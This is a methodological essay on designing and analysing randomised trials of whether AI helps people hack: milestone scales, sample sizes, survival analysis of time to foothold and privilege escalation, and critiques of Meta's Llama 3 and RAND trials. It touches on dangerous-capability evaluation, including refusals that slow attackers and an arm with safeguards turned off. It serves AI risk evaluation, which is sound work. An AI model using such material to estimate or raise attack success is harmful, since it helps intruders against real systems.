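N = 12 × 7.85 / (0.747² × 0.939) = 180 people, or 90 per arm

That is about a fifth of the 432 per arm needed for flags alone. Whitehead's formula still gives about 406 per arm when applied to just two categories, flag and no flag, so the saving does not come from switching formulas.

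The difference comes from the term 1 − Σ p̄ᵢ³, which is large when people are spread across the categories and small when most are in one. It is 0.94 on the five-category scale and 0.21 for flags alone, where more than nine in ten people score zero. This also makes the ordered scale much less sensitive to errors in the assumed flag rate. If only 2% of the control arm captured the flag, the ordered scale would need about 91 people per arm, almost the same as before.

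Most of the reduction in sample size comes from including one milestone that about half the participants reach. A trial that tested only "weakness identified" would need 116 people per arm, not many more than the 90 needed with an ordered scale. But researchers rarely know in advance which milestone about half the participants will reach, and an ordered scale doesn't require them to.

Dividing a task into more than about five categories adds little statistical power. With k equally full categories, the term equals 1 − 1/k², which is 0.75 for two categories, 0.96 for five and 0.99 for ten. A range with 32 scored steps could therefore reduce the sample by only about 4% compared with five well-chosen categories. Julious and colleagues found a similar pattern with an anxiety questionnaire for cancer patients. A trial needed 414 patients when the scores were split into two categories, 310 with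 four and 282 with 15. They concluded that five categories are usually enough.

The fivefold saving in the hacking example is unusually large because participants so rarely capture the flag. *Update on the Preventive Antibiotics in Stroke Study (PASS)* describes a trial that cut its planned sample by about a fifth, from 3,200 patients to 2,550, by replacing a yes-or-no outcome with the full range of a disability scale. A trial on an easy hacking task, where half the control arm captured the flag, would also gain much less from an ordered scale.

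Whitehead's formula is an approximation, and *Unified and Simple Sample Size Calculations for Individual or Cluster Randomized Trials* (2025) reports that it overestimates the required sample when there are very few categories. A more worrying error could arise if AI pushed people towards both ends of the scale, for example by helping some reach the flag and leading others into a dead end. Phaibulpanich (2026), in *How Wrong Can a Rank-Based Sample-Size Calculation Be?*, studied the related calculation for tests that compare ranks. In one invented case, every control patient finished in the middle of three categories, while treatment moved five-eighths of patients up and three-eighths down. The usual calculation gave a sample of 140 people, but the trial needed 235. Phaibulpanich proved that, with equal arms, the true requirement is at most 77.8% above the calculated one, and found errors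 of only a few percent in real trials and in 4,711 simulated cases.

### When AI helps only with the early milestones

So far the example has assumed that AI improves the odds of every milestone equally. Suppose instead that it helps people find the services and identify the weakness, but does nothing to help them get in:

| Milestone | Without AI | With AI | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services found | 80% | 89.4% | 2.11 |
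| Weakness identified | 50% | 67.8% | 2.11 |
| Foothold | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Flag | 5% | 5% | 1 |

The ordered test can still show a positive result, a little under half the time with 90 people per arm, about 80% of the time with 200, and about 98% of the time with 432. Researchers who recruited 432 people per arm, enough to study flags, and then analysed the ordered scale would almost certainly report uplift even though nobody broke in who wouldn't have done so anyway.

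The test correctly shows that people in the AI arm tended to get further. It is a mistake to treat this result as evidence about break-ins, but the usual way of reporting it encourages readers to do so.

Researchers generally analyse an ordered scale with a *proportional-odds model*, which summarises the effect of AI in a single odds ratio. The model assumes that this ratio is the same wherever the scale is cut, whether success means finding the services, getting a foothold or capturing the flag. *Borrowing Information Across Outcomes* describes the model as borrowing information about the treatment effect from one outcome level to another. This borrowing provides the extra power, but it can mislead if AI's effect differs between levels, because the estimate for capturing the flag relies mainly on people who never came close to doing so.

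In the changed example the assumption is false, because the true odds ratios are 2.11, 2.11, 1 and 1. The model fitted to this example's rates gives an overall odds ratio of about 1.7. A reader who applied that ratio to the control arm's 5% flag rate would conclude that AI raises the rate to about 8%, when the true rate with AI is still 5%.

Harrell (2020), in *Violation of Proportional Odds is Not Fatal*, defends the proportional odds model even when its assumption fails. The overall odds ratio is then a kind of average, and it corresponds closely to the probability that a randomly chosen person in one arm did better than a randomly chosen person in the other. In the changed example that probability is about 58%, counting ties as half. But Harrell also warns that the average can mislead about a particular level. In a medical trial, it may show a benefit even though the treatment increases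 deaths. Capturing the flag is the comparable outcome in an uplift trial, because it is the rarest outcome and the one people care about most.

An ordered analysis can also lose power when the proportional odds assumption fails. In the simulations of *Model-Assisted Bayesian Estimators of Transparent Population Level Summary Measures for Ordinal Outcomes* (2025), the ordered analysis had more power than every yes-or-no split when the assumption held. When it didn't hold, a split at the point where the treatment had its largest effect sometimes had more power. The same is true here, where the ordered scale now needs about 200 people per arm and "weakness identified" alone needs 116.

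One safeguard is to report a separate odds ratio for each milestone beside the overall one, but this works only for milestones that enough people reach. Suppose a trial had 200 people per arm and its results matched the changed example, with 10 flags in each arm. The 95% confidence interval for the flag odds ratio would run from about 0.4 to 2.5, so the trial could not distinguish no effect on flags from the odds ratio of 2.11 in the original example. With 40 footholds in each arm, the interval for footholds would run from about 0.6 to 1.6, which excludes 2.11. In a trial of moderate size, the foothold is therefore probably the best check on whether early gains carried through to access. Sample-size calculations do not establish whether those gains predict completed intrusions.

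### Several milestones from one person

Ninety people with four milestones each produce 360 results, but these contain much less information than 360 independent observations would. Anyone who captured the flag in this example must also have reached a foothold, and a skilled person tends to do well at every stage.

If the four milestones were independent, the variance of a person's milestone count in the control arm would be the sum of p(1 − p) over the four, which is 0.62. The true variance is 1.25, about twice as large. An analysis that assumed independence would therefore underestimate the uncertainty, and a test meant to give false positives 5% of the time would give them about 17% of the time.

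Naqvi and colleagues describe the same problem in trials that assign whole classes of students to an arm, and correct for it with a *design effect*:

DE = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Researchers multiply the sample size calculated for independent observations by DE to get the size they need. In the formula, m is the number of observations in each group, and ICC, the intraclass correlation, measures how similar observations from the same group are. Here each group is one person's four milestones, and an ICC of 0.34 gives the doubling found above.

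An ordered scale largely removes the problem because each person contributes one rank. The problem returns if each person attempts several tasks. Hong and colleagues gave every participant five tasks. When they pooled success rates across tasks, their main model included a term for each participant's skill, so that one very able person's results would not be treated as five independent successes.

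Their trial also shows why many favourable milestones can make the evidence look stronger than it is. They divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI arm was ahead at 21 of them. If the steps were independent and AI had no effect, the chance of the AI arm leading at 21 or more steps would be about one in 180,000. But anyone who reached a late step was also counted at the earlier ones, so an arm could lead for most of a task because a few more of its participants started well.

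When Hong and colleagues instead gave each participant one rank per task and fitted proportional-odds models, the probability that AI helped ranged from 81% to 96% across the four tasks. This is suggestive evidence, but the task with the lowest probability still had about a 19% chance that AI did not help.

### Weights and the example of SOLVE+

The choice of weights can determine whether a trial finds uplift. The table below shows the chance that a trial with 200 people per arm would find a statistically significant difference in the changed example, where AI improves only the first two milestones.

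| Score | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|
| Flag only | 5%, all false alarms |
| Count, with every milestone equal | 74% |
| Ordered scale | 80% |
| Weights of 5, 10, 25 and 60 | 17% |
| Separate tests with a Bonferroni correction | 88% for "weakness identified"; about 1% each for foothold and flag |

The same people did the same things in every row. Researchers could choose equal weights to show that AI was dangerous, or put most of the points on the flag to show that it was safe, and they could defend either choice. Separate tests are the most informative here because they are likely to detect the early gain without suggesting that it extended to footholds.

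Weighting milestones by difficulty seems less arbitrary, and at least one detailed system for rating difficulty exists. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes how the company, which evaluates AI models' hacking abilities, rates simulated cyber operations. The people who design a scenario divide it into steps and score each step on five capabilities, such as reconnaissance, exploit development and avoiding detection. Written guidelines anchor the scores. For one part of reconnaissance, a step scores 0 if the designers supply the target's exact address, and 3 if the attacker must combine a few related sources. The capability scores are then merged into one score for the step:

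step score = ln(Σ e^(cᵢ) − (n − 1))

Here cᵢ is the score for capability i, n is the number of capabilities, and e is about 2.718. Because each score becomes an exponent, the hardest capability largely determines the result. A step that scores 3.0 on exploit development and 1.9 on avoiding detection gets a combined score of 3.2, whereas adding the two scores would give 4.9. The same formula combines the step scores into a scenario score, with up to two points added for the difficulty of planning the whole operation.

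Irregular designed these scores to rate scenarios before anyone uses those scenarios to test an AI system, not to score people, and a trial that used them as weights would have problems. In Irregular's worked example, based on the methods of a Russian state hacking group, moving to a second machine scores 3.4 and a later step of collecting data scores 0.8. If these scores are used directly as points, the move is worth about four times as much as the collection. But Irregular describes each point on the scale as a roughly exponential increase in difficulty. If each weight is e raised to the score, the move is worth more than 13 times as much. Using the scenario formula to add up a participant's completed steps would be more extreme still, since ten steps scored at 1.0 would total only 2.9, less than that single move.

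The scores also include the difficulty of avoiding detection, which participants don't face on a range with no defenders. Irregular acknowledges that the scale is subjective, although it uses reference tables and peer review to make scoring more consistent.

Irregular suggests that the scores can be used to estimate uplift. It reasons that a model that can complete a step rated at expert level gives its user expert-level capability, and that the uplift is the gap between that and what the person could do alone. This is a reasonable way to find the steps where uplift might be largest, but it infers uplift from the model's own performance, whereas a randomised trial measures what people achieve with the model. In a trial, SOLVE+ ratings would be more useful for choosing tasks of suitable difficulty, or as one of several sets of weights in a secondary analysis.

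### Registering the score and the main analysis

Because many scores are defensible, researchers should publicly commit to one before seeing any results. The registered plan should include the milestone rules, the order of the milestones, any weights, how skipped milestones are treated, the main test, and the correction for multiple tests. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends fixing all evaluation criteria before data collection and reporting both the original and the revised analysis if a measure has to change.

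Researchers should also choose the analysis before they calculate the sample size. In *Minimising sample size across analysis strategies in preclinical research*, Ellenbach, Wilcke and colleagues (2026) calculated the sample a hypothetical trial with a five-category outcome would need under three reasonable analyses. A comparison of averages needed 308 people per group, a proportional-odds model 340 and a rank test 344, so a researcher trying to save money would choose the comparison of averages. But these figures depended on estimated outcome rates. If the true rates were slightly different, the comparison of averages would need 604 people, more than either alternative. Choosing the analysis with the smallest calculated sample tends to select the one for which planning errors most underestimate the sample needed. In simulations based on a real cancer study in mice, choosing this way substantially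 reduced power in several settings, especially when effects were moderate and the planning data uncertain.

Researchers can still change their plans after registering a trial. Hong and colleagues registered their trial before it began, and registered a detailed analysis plan after it had started but before they knew which participants were in which arm. Between the two registrations, they replaced their main test because completions were too rare for the original to be reliable. After the study ended, while still blind to the arms, they also lowered the success threshold for one task. They disclosed these changes, so readers can judge them.

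Their handling of multiple tests is more debatable. They did not correct for testing four secondary tasks, reasoning that each reflected a distinct skill. The clearest result was for growing cells, with a p-value of 0.025 among participants who attended nearly every session. A Bonferroni correction for four tests would have lowered the significance threshold to 0.0125. Hong and colleagues treated their step-by-step results as exploratory, which is appropriate because the analysis could have been set up in many ways.

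*Principles and Guidelines* goes further and recommends a threshold of 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI. In the original example, this would raise the number of people needed per arm from 90 to about 150 on the ordered scale and from 432 to about 730 on flags. The stricter threshold would reduce false positives, but it would not help with the changed example, where the early gain is real and a large enough trial will detect it at any threshold.

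A fixed sequence of tests deals with that case more directly. Researchers register the ordered scale as the main test and the foothold as the second, which they run only if the first shows a significant difference. Each test can then use a 5% significance level without raising the overall chance of a false alarm above 5%. With about 150 people per arm, the foothold test would have 80% power if AI improved every milestone as in the original example. If AI helped only with the early stages, the ordered test would probably detect the gain with a somewhat larger sample, and the foothold test would usually show no significant difference.

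## Measuring time to foothold and privilege escalation

Omar and Lena get the same credit on an ordered scale for getting into the target, although Lena took 61 minutes and Omar took 230. A defender would have had almost three more hours to notice Omar. Researchers have to compare times like these to find out whether AI makes people faster, but on a hard task most participants never get in, so researchers have no entry time for them.

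### Session clocks and stage clocks

A *session clock* starts when the platform opens the task and stops when the participant reaches the milestone. A *stage clock* starts when the participant reaches the previous milestone. Omar's times, in minutes, look quite different on the two clocks:

| Milestone | Session clock | Stage clock |
|---|---|---|
| Service found | 50 | 50 |
| Weakness identified | 90 | 40 |
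| Foothold | 230 | 140 |
| Administrator control | Not reached by 240 | Not reached within 10 |

Stage clocks show where the time went, and most of Omar's went on attack code that didn't work. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) used them in a study of Meta's Llama 3 model, starting each phase when the previous one ended. But an error in timing one milestone affects two stages. If the log puts the discovery of a weakness ten minutes too late, the search for it looks ten minutes too long and the attack ten minutes too short.

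The session clock should start at an event whose timing AI access cannot affect. Random assignment is the safest choice. If researchers assign people days in advance, they can start the clock when the task opens, but they still have to account for anyone who learned which arm they were in and then didn't turn up. The first command is a bad choice because an AI user might spend ten minutes describing the task to a chatbot before running one, and those minutes would be left out of the AI arm's times.

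### Keeping people who never get in

Dana did not get a foothold within 240 minutes, so we know only that it would have taken longer. Statisticians call this *censoring*, which means that observation stopped before the participant reached the milestone. Someone who leaves after 90 minutes without a foothold is censored at 90 minutes.

Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed to study the time until death or relapse, makes use of these incomplete times. Its basic tool is the survival curve, the share of people who have not yet reached the milestone at each time t:

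S(t) = probability that T > t

Here T is the time a person takes to gain a foothold. The curve starts at 1 and falls as people succeed, so in an uplift trial a faster fall means that attackers gained a foothold sooner.

The usual way to estimate the curve is the Kaplan–Meier method. Each time somebody gets in, it multiplies the curve by the share of the remaining people who did not:

S(t) = product of (1 − dⱼ/nⱼ) over all times tⱼ up to t

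At time tⱼ, dⱼ of the nⱼ people still under observation without a foothold gain one. Suppose an arm consists of Lena, Omar, Dana and a fourth participant, Priya, who leaves after 90 minutes with no foothold. Lena gains a foothold at 61 minutes. She is one of four people without one, so the curve falls to 0.75. Priya's departure doesn't change the curve, but it leaves only Omar and Dana under observation without a foothold. Omar gains one at 230 minutes. He is one of two, so the curve falls to 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375.

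The method therefore estimates that 62.5% of people like these would have a foothold by the end, although researchers saw only two of the four get one. The estimate is higher because the method assumes that Priya, who left after 90 minutes, was as likely as Omar and Dana to get a foothold after that point. This is reasonable if Priya left to catch a train, but the estimate is too high if Priya left because the task seemed hopeless.

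Researchers can read a median time off the curve only if the curve falls to one half, so they can't report one for a task where only 10% of people get in.

### Comparing two arms

The *log-rank test* asks whether the AI arm gets in more often than it should if AI made no difference. Suppose 60 AI users and 80 control participants still have no foothold when the next person gets in. If AI had no effect, the chance that this person is an AI user would be 60/140, or 0.43. The test adds up the gaps between what happened and what researchers would expect at every such moment:

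Z = Σ(Oⱼ − Eⱼ) / √(ΣVⱼ), where Eⱼ = dⱼ × n₁ⱼ / nⱼ

Oⱼ is the number of AI users who gain a foothold at time tⱼ, Eⱼ is the expected number, and n₁ⱼ is the number of AI users still without a foothold. Vⱼ is the variance of Oⱼ. When people gain a foothold one at a time, Vⱼ is the AI arm's share of those remaining multiplied by the control arm's share, here 0.43 × 0.57, or about 0.24. A Z above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

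The test gives no size for the effect. For that, researchers usually report a *hazard ratio*. The hazard is the rate at which people reach the milestone at a given moment, among those who have not yet reached it:

h(t) = [probability of reaching it between t and t + Δ, given T ≥ t] / Δ, for a very small Δ

HR = h₁(t) / h₀(t)

The subscript 1 marks the AI arm and 0 the control arm. A ratio of 2 means that, among participants who are still trying, AI users get in at twice the rate of control participants. A ratio above 1 therefore indicates uplift, whereas in medicine a ratio below 1 is usually the good result, because the event is something like death.

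A single hazard ratio makes sense only if the ratio stays roughly constant through the session, and it might not. AI users could start slowly while they write prompts and then overtake the control arm, or they could quickly find the textbook weaknesses and gain nothing afterwards. Royston and Parmar (2013), in *Restricted mean survival time*, argue that in such cases the estimated ratio also depends on how long the trial runs, so a two-hour and a four-hour session could produce different estimates for the same tool. Royston and Parmar conclude that the hazard ratio is unsuitable as a general measure of a treatment's effect.

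The hazard ratio can change over time even when AI's benefit to each participant is constant. Suppose half the participants are skilled and get in at a rate of 0.6 per hour, the other half get in at 0.1 per hour, and AI doubles both rates. The hazard ratio is 2 at the start but about 1.4 after two hours, because most of the skilled people in the AI arm have already got in and those still trying are mostly unskilled. Someone who looked only at the second half of the session might conclude that AI had become less useful. Post, van den Heuvel and Putter (2024), in *The built-in selection bias of hazard ratios formalized using structural causal models*, point out that randomisation doesn't prevent this, because it makes the arms comparable at the start but not among the people who remain later.

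Royston and Parmar recommend the *restricted mean* instead. This is the average time to the milestone up to a fixed limit, with everyone who has not reached it by then counted at the limit. It equals the area under the survival curve:

μ = average of min(T, t*) = ∫ S(t) dt, from 0 to t*

In a four-hour session, the natural limit t* is four hours. For the arm with Lena, Omar, Dana and Priya, the area under the curve up to t* is 61 × 1 + 169 × 0.75 + 10 × 0.375, or about 192 minutes. This is the arm's restricted mean. The effect of AI is the difference between the two arms' restricted means, which is the area between their curves. This difference is in minutes, so readers can understand it without knowing what a hazard is, and it doesn't require a constant hazard ratio.

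### How many footholds a trial needs

The power of a log-rank test depends on the number of people who reach the milestone, rather than the number who take part. The formula comes from the statistician David Schoenfeld. Oncostat's *Sample Size computation methods for survival endpoints* derives it from the fact that, with equal arms, the estimated logarithm of the hazard ratio has a variance of about 4/e, where e is the total number of events in both arms. Each foothold supplies about the same amount of information, whenever it happens. For 80% power at the 5% level, the true log hazard ratio has to be at least 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors from zero, which gives:

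e = 4 × (z_α + z_β)² / (ln HR)²

For a hazard ratio of 2:

e = 4 × 7.85 / 0.693² = about 65 footholds

Detecting a hazard ratio of 2 would take about 65 footholds, and detecting a ratio of 1.5 would take about 191. To calculate how many participants they need, researchers divide the number of footholds by the proportion of people they expect to get one, averaged over the two arms. If 5% of the control arm get a foothold, 95% don't. With a constant hazard ratio of 2, the share of AI users who don't is 0.95², or 90.25%, so 9.75% do. The average is about 7.4%, so 65 footholds require about 886 people, or 443 per arm.

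The next table repeats this calculation for easier milestones. The last column shows how many people the trial would need if researchers ignored the times and compared only how many people got in.

| Controls who reach it | AI users who reach it | Per arm, using times | Per arm, ignoring times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.75% | 443 | 471 |
| 20% | 36% | 117 | 120 |
| 50% | 75% | 52 | 55 |
| 80% | 96% | 37 | 61 |
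| 95% | 99.75% | 34 | 174 |

When few people reach the milestone, recording times barely reduces the sample size needed. The two formulas use slightly different approximations, so even the 6% reduction in the first row may not be real. Times become valuable when nearly everyone reaches the milestone, because AI then mainly affects how soon people succeed rather than how many do. Time is therefore a good outcome for finding services, or for gaining a foothold on an easy task. On a hard task, researchers gain far more statistical power by adding earlier milestones than by timing a few footholds.

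### The error of timing only those who finish

Comparing average times between arms using only the participants who finished can make an AI that helps participants appear to slow them down.

Suppose 100 people work without AI in a four-hour session, and 10 of them finish, in 2 hours on average. With AI, those same ten would take 1.5 hours each. Ten others, who would have failed without it, finish in 3.5 hours each. The remaining 80 fail either way. In a trial with 100 such people in each arm, the results would be:

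| | Control arm | AI arm |
|---|---|---|
| People who finish | 10 | 20 |
| Mean time among finishers | 2 hours | 2.5 hours |
| Restricted mean over all 100 | 3.8 hours | 3.7 hours |

The AI arm's finishers took half an hour longer on average, yet AI slowed nobody down. The average rose because AI added ten slow finishers, who in the control arm would have contributed no time at all. The restricted mean has the right sign because it counts every person in both arms:

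Control: (10 × 2 + 90 × 4) / 100 = 3.8 hours

AI: (10 × 1.5 + 10 × 3.5 + 80 × 4) / 100 = 3.7 hours

The error can also go the other way. If AI left the first ten at 2 hours and enabled ten others to finish in half an hour, the mean among finishers would fall to 1.25 hours, and a reader would think AI had sped up the first ten when it hadn't. The direction of the bias depends on how fast the additional finishers are, which cannot be determined by comparing finishers. The RAND trial estimated that novices finished 2.2 times faster with AI, but the estimate was not statistically significant and is open to this error because it covers only those who completed a challenge.

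The restricted mean counts a failure as a finish at exactly four hours, so turning a certain failure into a success at 3.5 hours appears as a gain of only 30 minutes. This makes the effect hard to detect. If every control finisher took exactly 2 hours, a trial would need about 722 people per arm to detect the fall in the restricted mean from 3.8 to 3.7 hours with 80% power, but only about 196 to detect the rise in finishers from 10% to 20%. Researchers should report both the restricted mean and the percentage who finish, since the restricted mean alone would not show that AI had doubled the number of people who succeeded.

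### Why stage clocks have the same flaw

A stage clock for privilege escalation includes only people who already have a foothold. AI changes who those people are.

Suppose 20 of 100 control participants, all of them skilled, get a foothold and then take 40 minutes to gain administrator control. With AI, those 20 would take 30 minutes. AI also helps 20 less-skilled participants get a foothold, and they then take 80 minutes. The average escalation time rises from 40 to 55 minutes, although AI sped up everyone who would have gotten a foothold without it.

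Survival methods do not solve this problem, because a person who never got in has no escalation time at all. Those methods handle censoring, as when a person runs out of time in a four-hour session and their time is known only to be longer than four hours. Medical statisticians call the equivalent problem *truncation by death*. *Analysis of randomised trials with long-term follow-up* (2018) gives the example of a trial that compares knee surgery with other treatment and measures pain after a year. If surgery affects who survives, and some characteristic affects both survival and pain, the survivors in the two arms are no longer comparable. In a hacking trial, skill is such a characteristic, since it affects both whether people get in and how quickly they escalate.

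Starting a separate clock for each stage also makes censoring harder to handle. Omar gained a foothold with ten minutes left, while Lena had three hours to escalate. Slower people tend to gain a foothold later and have less time left to escalate, so they are probably the ones whose escalation times are censored. This violates the Kaplan–Meier assumption that censoring is independent of the time being measured, even if nobody leaves before the end.

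The simplest remedy is to measure the time from random assignment to administrator control, including everyone in each arm. If the AI arm gains control sooner or more often, researchers can attribute the difference to AI because assignment was random. They still have to assume that anyone who left early would have done about as well as those who stayed. This analysis doesn't show which stage AI sped up.

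### Multi-state models

A *multi-state model* follows each participant through a set of states, such as no access, foothold and administrator control, and estimates how quickly people move between them. It also allows direct moves, such as from no access to administrator control. Gorfine, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *An Overview and Recent Developments in the Analysis of Multistate Processes*, define the rate of moving from state k to state l as:

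λₖₗ(t) = [probability of being in l at t + Δ, given being in k just before t and the history so far] / Δ, for a very small Δ

This is the hazard again, with a separate one for each possible move. Researchers have to decide when its clock starts. In a *Markov* model, the rate depends on the current state and the time since the session began, which fits if people tire or start to rush near the deadline. In a *semi-Markov* model, it depends on the time since the person entered the current state, which fits if the chance of escalating depends mainly on how long someone has been trying. Both are plausible for hacking, and *Exploring different research questions via complex multi-state models* (2023) describes using whichever clock suits each move. To test the Markov version, researchers can add the time at which a person got the foothold to the model, as *Cost-effectiveness Analysis in R Using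 a Multi-state Modeling Survival Analysis Framework* (2016) suggests. If the escalation rate depends on when people got in, the session clock alone is not enough.

The model's most useful result for an uplift trial is the share of each arm in each state over time. Suppose that after four hours 20 of 100 control participants have gained a foothold, including 8 with administrator access, while 40 of 100 AI users have gained a foothold, including 14 with administrator access. Comparing 8% of the control arm with 14% of the AI arm is fair because both percentages count every participant in the arm.

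Among those who got in, though, the share who escalated has fallen from 40% to 35%. AI may be less help with escalation, or it may only have helped less skilled people get a foothold. Researchers can use a multi-state model to adjust for differences in skill they measured before the session, such as scores on a short hacking test. To attribute the remaining difference in escalation rates to AI, they have to assume that the people with footholds in the two groups don't differ in any other way that affects how quickly they escalate. This is a strong assumption that the trial's own data cannot confirm.

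### People who would finish in either arm

Another approach is to ask how much faster AI makes people who would have finished anyway. Statisticians call it *principal stratification*. In the notation from the first section, it sorts people by what would happen to them in both arms:

| Would finish without AI | Would finish with AI | People per 100 in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 10 |
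| No | Yes | 10 |
| Yes | No | 0 |
| No | No | 80 |

The people in the first row have a time in both arms, so the difference between their times has a clear meaning. In the example, they are half an hour faster with AI. But researchers see each person in only one arm and cannot tell which row that person belongs to.

They usually begin by assuming that the third row is empty, which is called *monotonicity*. *Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials* (2026) makes this assumption for a trial of remote care for older people, where it seems reasonable that the treatment would not shorten anyone's life. The assumption is less safe for AI, which can lead a capable person into a dead end. If it holds, every control finisher belongs to the first row, and the 20 finishers in the AI arm are a mix of the first two rows.

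Since 10 of 100 control participants finished, about half of the 20 AI finishers should be people who would have finished anyway. If they are the ten fastest, their average is 1.5 hours and AI saved them half an hour. If they are the ten slowest, their average is 3.5 hours and AI slowed them down by an hour and a half. The data are consistent with any average effect between these two. Researchers need further assumptions to narrow the range. For example, assuming that everyone who would finish without AI is at least as fast with it as anyone who needs it would rule out a slowdown here.

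Even a precise estimate would describe the people who need AI least. A government worried about newcomers to hacking would care more about the second row, so this estimate is better as a supplement than as the main result.

### Breaks, waiting and refusals

Researchers can stop the clock for a lunch break that they schedule for everyone, provided that no AI agent keeps working through it. Stopping it for breaks that participants choose is a problem, because an AI user can leave an agent running during the break. The agent would then make progress during time that isn't counted for the AI arm.

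Time spent waiting for a model to reply should count too, because waiting is part of using the model, though it may be a small part. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recorded the screens of experienced programmers and labelled their activity at intervals of about ten seconds. Waiting for AI output took up 4% of their time, although they were also idle somewhat more when allowed to use AI.

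Agents that run for longer make a person's working time much harder to measure. When the research organisation METR (2026) repeated its programming study with newer tools, some programmers said they did unrelated work while an agent ran and found it hard to report how long a task had taken. Elapsed time determines how long a defender has to respond, and the attacker's working time determines how many targets one person can attack. Researchers could record both but should choose one as the main outcome before the trial. Elapsed time is easier to define in the same way for both arms.

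Refusals also slow participants down. Half of the AI users in the RAND trial met one, according to Aguirre and colleagues, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up requests. A trial of a model with its safeguards on should count that time, because safeguards are partly meant to slow attackers down. Subtracting it would not show how fast participants would have been without safeguards, since a refusal may lead someone to change their whole plan of attack. Measuring that speed requires a third arm, in which participants use the same model with its safeguards off.

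An outage is harder to classify. It is arguably an accident of the trial rather than an effect of the model, but pausing the clock only for AI users gives them extra time to think. Pausing both arms together would be fairer. The problem is worse when a session cannot resume the same day. In the study by Wan and colleagues, an outage forced seven experts to do the AI half of the experiment on a later day.

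Dropout can be a more serious problem than any of these, because people may leave one arm more than the other. METR found that some programmers were less likely to complete tasks when they weren't allowed to use AI, and one completed none of those tasks. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists this kind of dropout among the threats to a trial's validity.

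Suppose 20 of 100 control participants give up after an hour, before anyone has gained a foothold, and 20 of the other 80 later gain one. If researchers treat those who gave up as censored, the Kaplan–Meier method estimates that 25% of the control arm would have gained a foothold. But if those people left because they were stuck and would never have succeeded, the correct figure is 20%. If nobody gave up in the AI arm and 25 of 100 participants gained a foothold, the study would show no uplift, when the true uplift was five percentage points.

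Researchers can reduce this problem by recording why each person left. They can reasonably count someone who gives up as having failed to get in within four hours, but it is better to treat someone whose computer breaks as censored. Where the reason is unclear, researchers can run the analysis twice, first assuming that the control participants who left would never have got in, and then assuming that they would have got in soon after leaving. If AI users are faster under both assumptions, dropout from the control arm does not explain the result.

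## Controlled trials that measured phases and time

Meta and RAND have each run a trial in which people attacked computers with and without AI while researchers tracked how far they got and how long they took. No novice completed an attack in Meta's trial, and almost nobody completed the harder challenges in RAND's, so most of the evidence about AI's effect comes from partial progress. In 2026 RAND gave its challenges to AI agents, which completed all of them. Almost any AI user might now be able to finish such tasks, but researchers chose their measures for tasks that almost nobody finishes.

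### Meta's trial of Llama 3

Wan and colleagues tested whether Meta's Llama 3 405B model, released in July 2024, helped people hack. They advertised in Meta's internal interest groups, and 141 employees volunteered. Of these, 97 were eligible, 85 booked a session and 62 completed one. Thirty-one of the 62 were experts, with experience such as professional penetration testing, hacking competitions or a recognised certification. The other 31 counted as novices, but they had technical backgrounds and already knew how to use a Linux terminal.

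Each participant spent one hour attacking a machine using a search engine, took a break of five to ten minutes, and then spent an hour attacking a different machine using a search engine and Llama 3. The goal each time was to run commands as root, the administrator account on Linux. The model ran without moderation in a chat window and had no connection to the attack machine, so participants copied text between the two.

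Both machines came from Hack The Box, a site for practising hacking, and its users mostly rate them among the easiest there. Wan and colleagues randomly chose which half of each group attacked which machine first, so any difference in difficulty between the machines would not have favoured either hour on average.

The study divided the attack into four phases. Participants timed themselves and noted when they thought they had completed each one. The study lead then read everyone's terminal transcripts, corrected the times, and left a phase blank if the transcript did not meet a stricter rule.

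| Phase | Participants reported it when they | The reviewer required that they |
|---|---|---|
| Network reconnaissance | Could name the services running on the target | Had found the relevant ports open with a scanner |
| Possible vulnerability identified | Had an idea of what to attack next | Had found the correct password or weakness |
| Vulnerability exploited | Could run commands on the target | Had run a first command there from an ordinary account |
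| Privilege escalated | Could run commands as root | Had run a first command as root or, on one machine, could read any file that root owned |

The corrections mattered most for the second phase, because a participant can be confident about what to attack and still be wrong. The rule for the first phase is less convincing, because the reviewer gave no credit to some participants who tried a tool on a service without having scanned for it. If Llama 3 suggested likely services to try, its users could have made progress that the rule missed. Wan and colleagues also don't report a second reading of the transcripts, so nobody knows how often the corrections were wrong.

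The 31 novices could complete at most 124 phases in each hour, four each. They completed 32 without AI and 39 with it, an increase of 22%. None of them gained root access in either hour. Experts completed 6% fewer phases with AI.

On phases that the same person completed in both the hour with AI and the hour without it, novices were faster with AI by an average of 9 minutes and 12 seconds, and experts by 1 minute and 44 seconds. These figures are more informative than the usual comparison of finishers because they compare each person's times with and without AI. They estimate AI's effect on people who would complete a phase either way, but they leave out every phase that someone completed only with AI.

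None of the differences in completion or speed was statistically significant. The log-rank tests gave p-values of 0.34 for novices and 0.75 for experts.

### AI always came second

Wan and colleagues randomised the order of the machines but not the order of the conditions. Every participant worked without AI first, so the comparison mixes two effects:

second hour − first hour = effect of AI + effect of going second

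Novices completed an average of 0.23 more phases in the second hour, when they had Llama 3, than in the first. If an hour's practice on one machine added 0.23 phases on the next, Llama 3 contributed nothing. If fatigue instead reduced the count by 0.1, Llama 3 contributed 0.33. The data fit both explanations equally well, and recruiting more people would not have shown which was right.

The order of the two hours could have helped or hurt performance in the second. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have reused techniques from the first hour. They also note that some sessions ran late, so participants with meetings to attend may have been in a hurry by the end. One participant let the model finish its long answers, thinking the observers wanted complete output, and reported that this slowed the work.

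A *crossover* trial solves most of this by giving half the participants AI first and the other half AI second. Suppose AI adds 0.1 phases and practice adds 0.2. Participants who get AI second complete 0.3 more phases with it than without it, those who get it first complete 0.1 fewer, and the average of the two differences is the true effect of 0.1.

The human study in *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) took this approach with a defensive task. Each participant repaired some software vulnerabilities with AI and others by hand, in a balanced crossover. The analysis also allowed for the fact that each person supplied several times, by adding a *frailty* term to the hazard:

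hᵢ(t) = uᵢ × h₀(t) × e^(βx)

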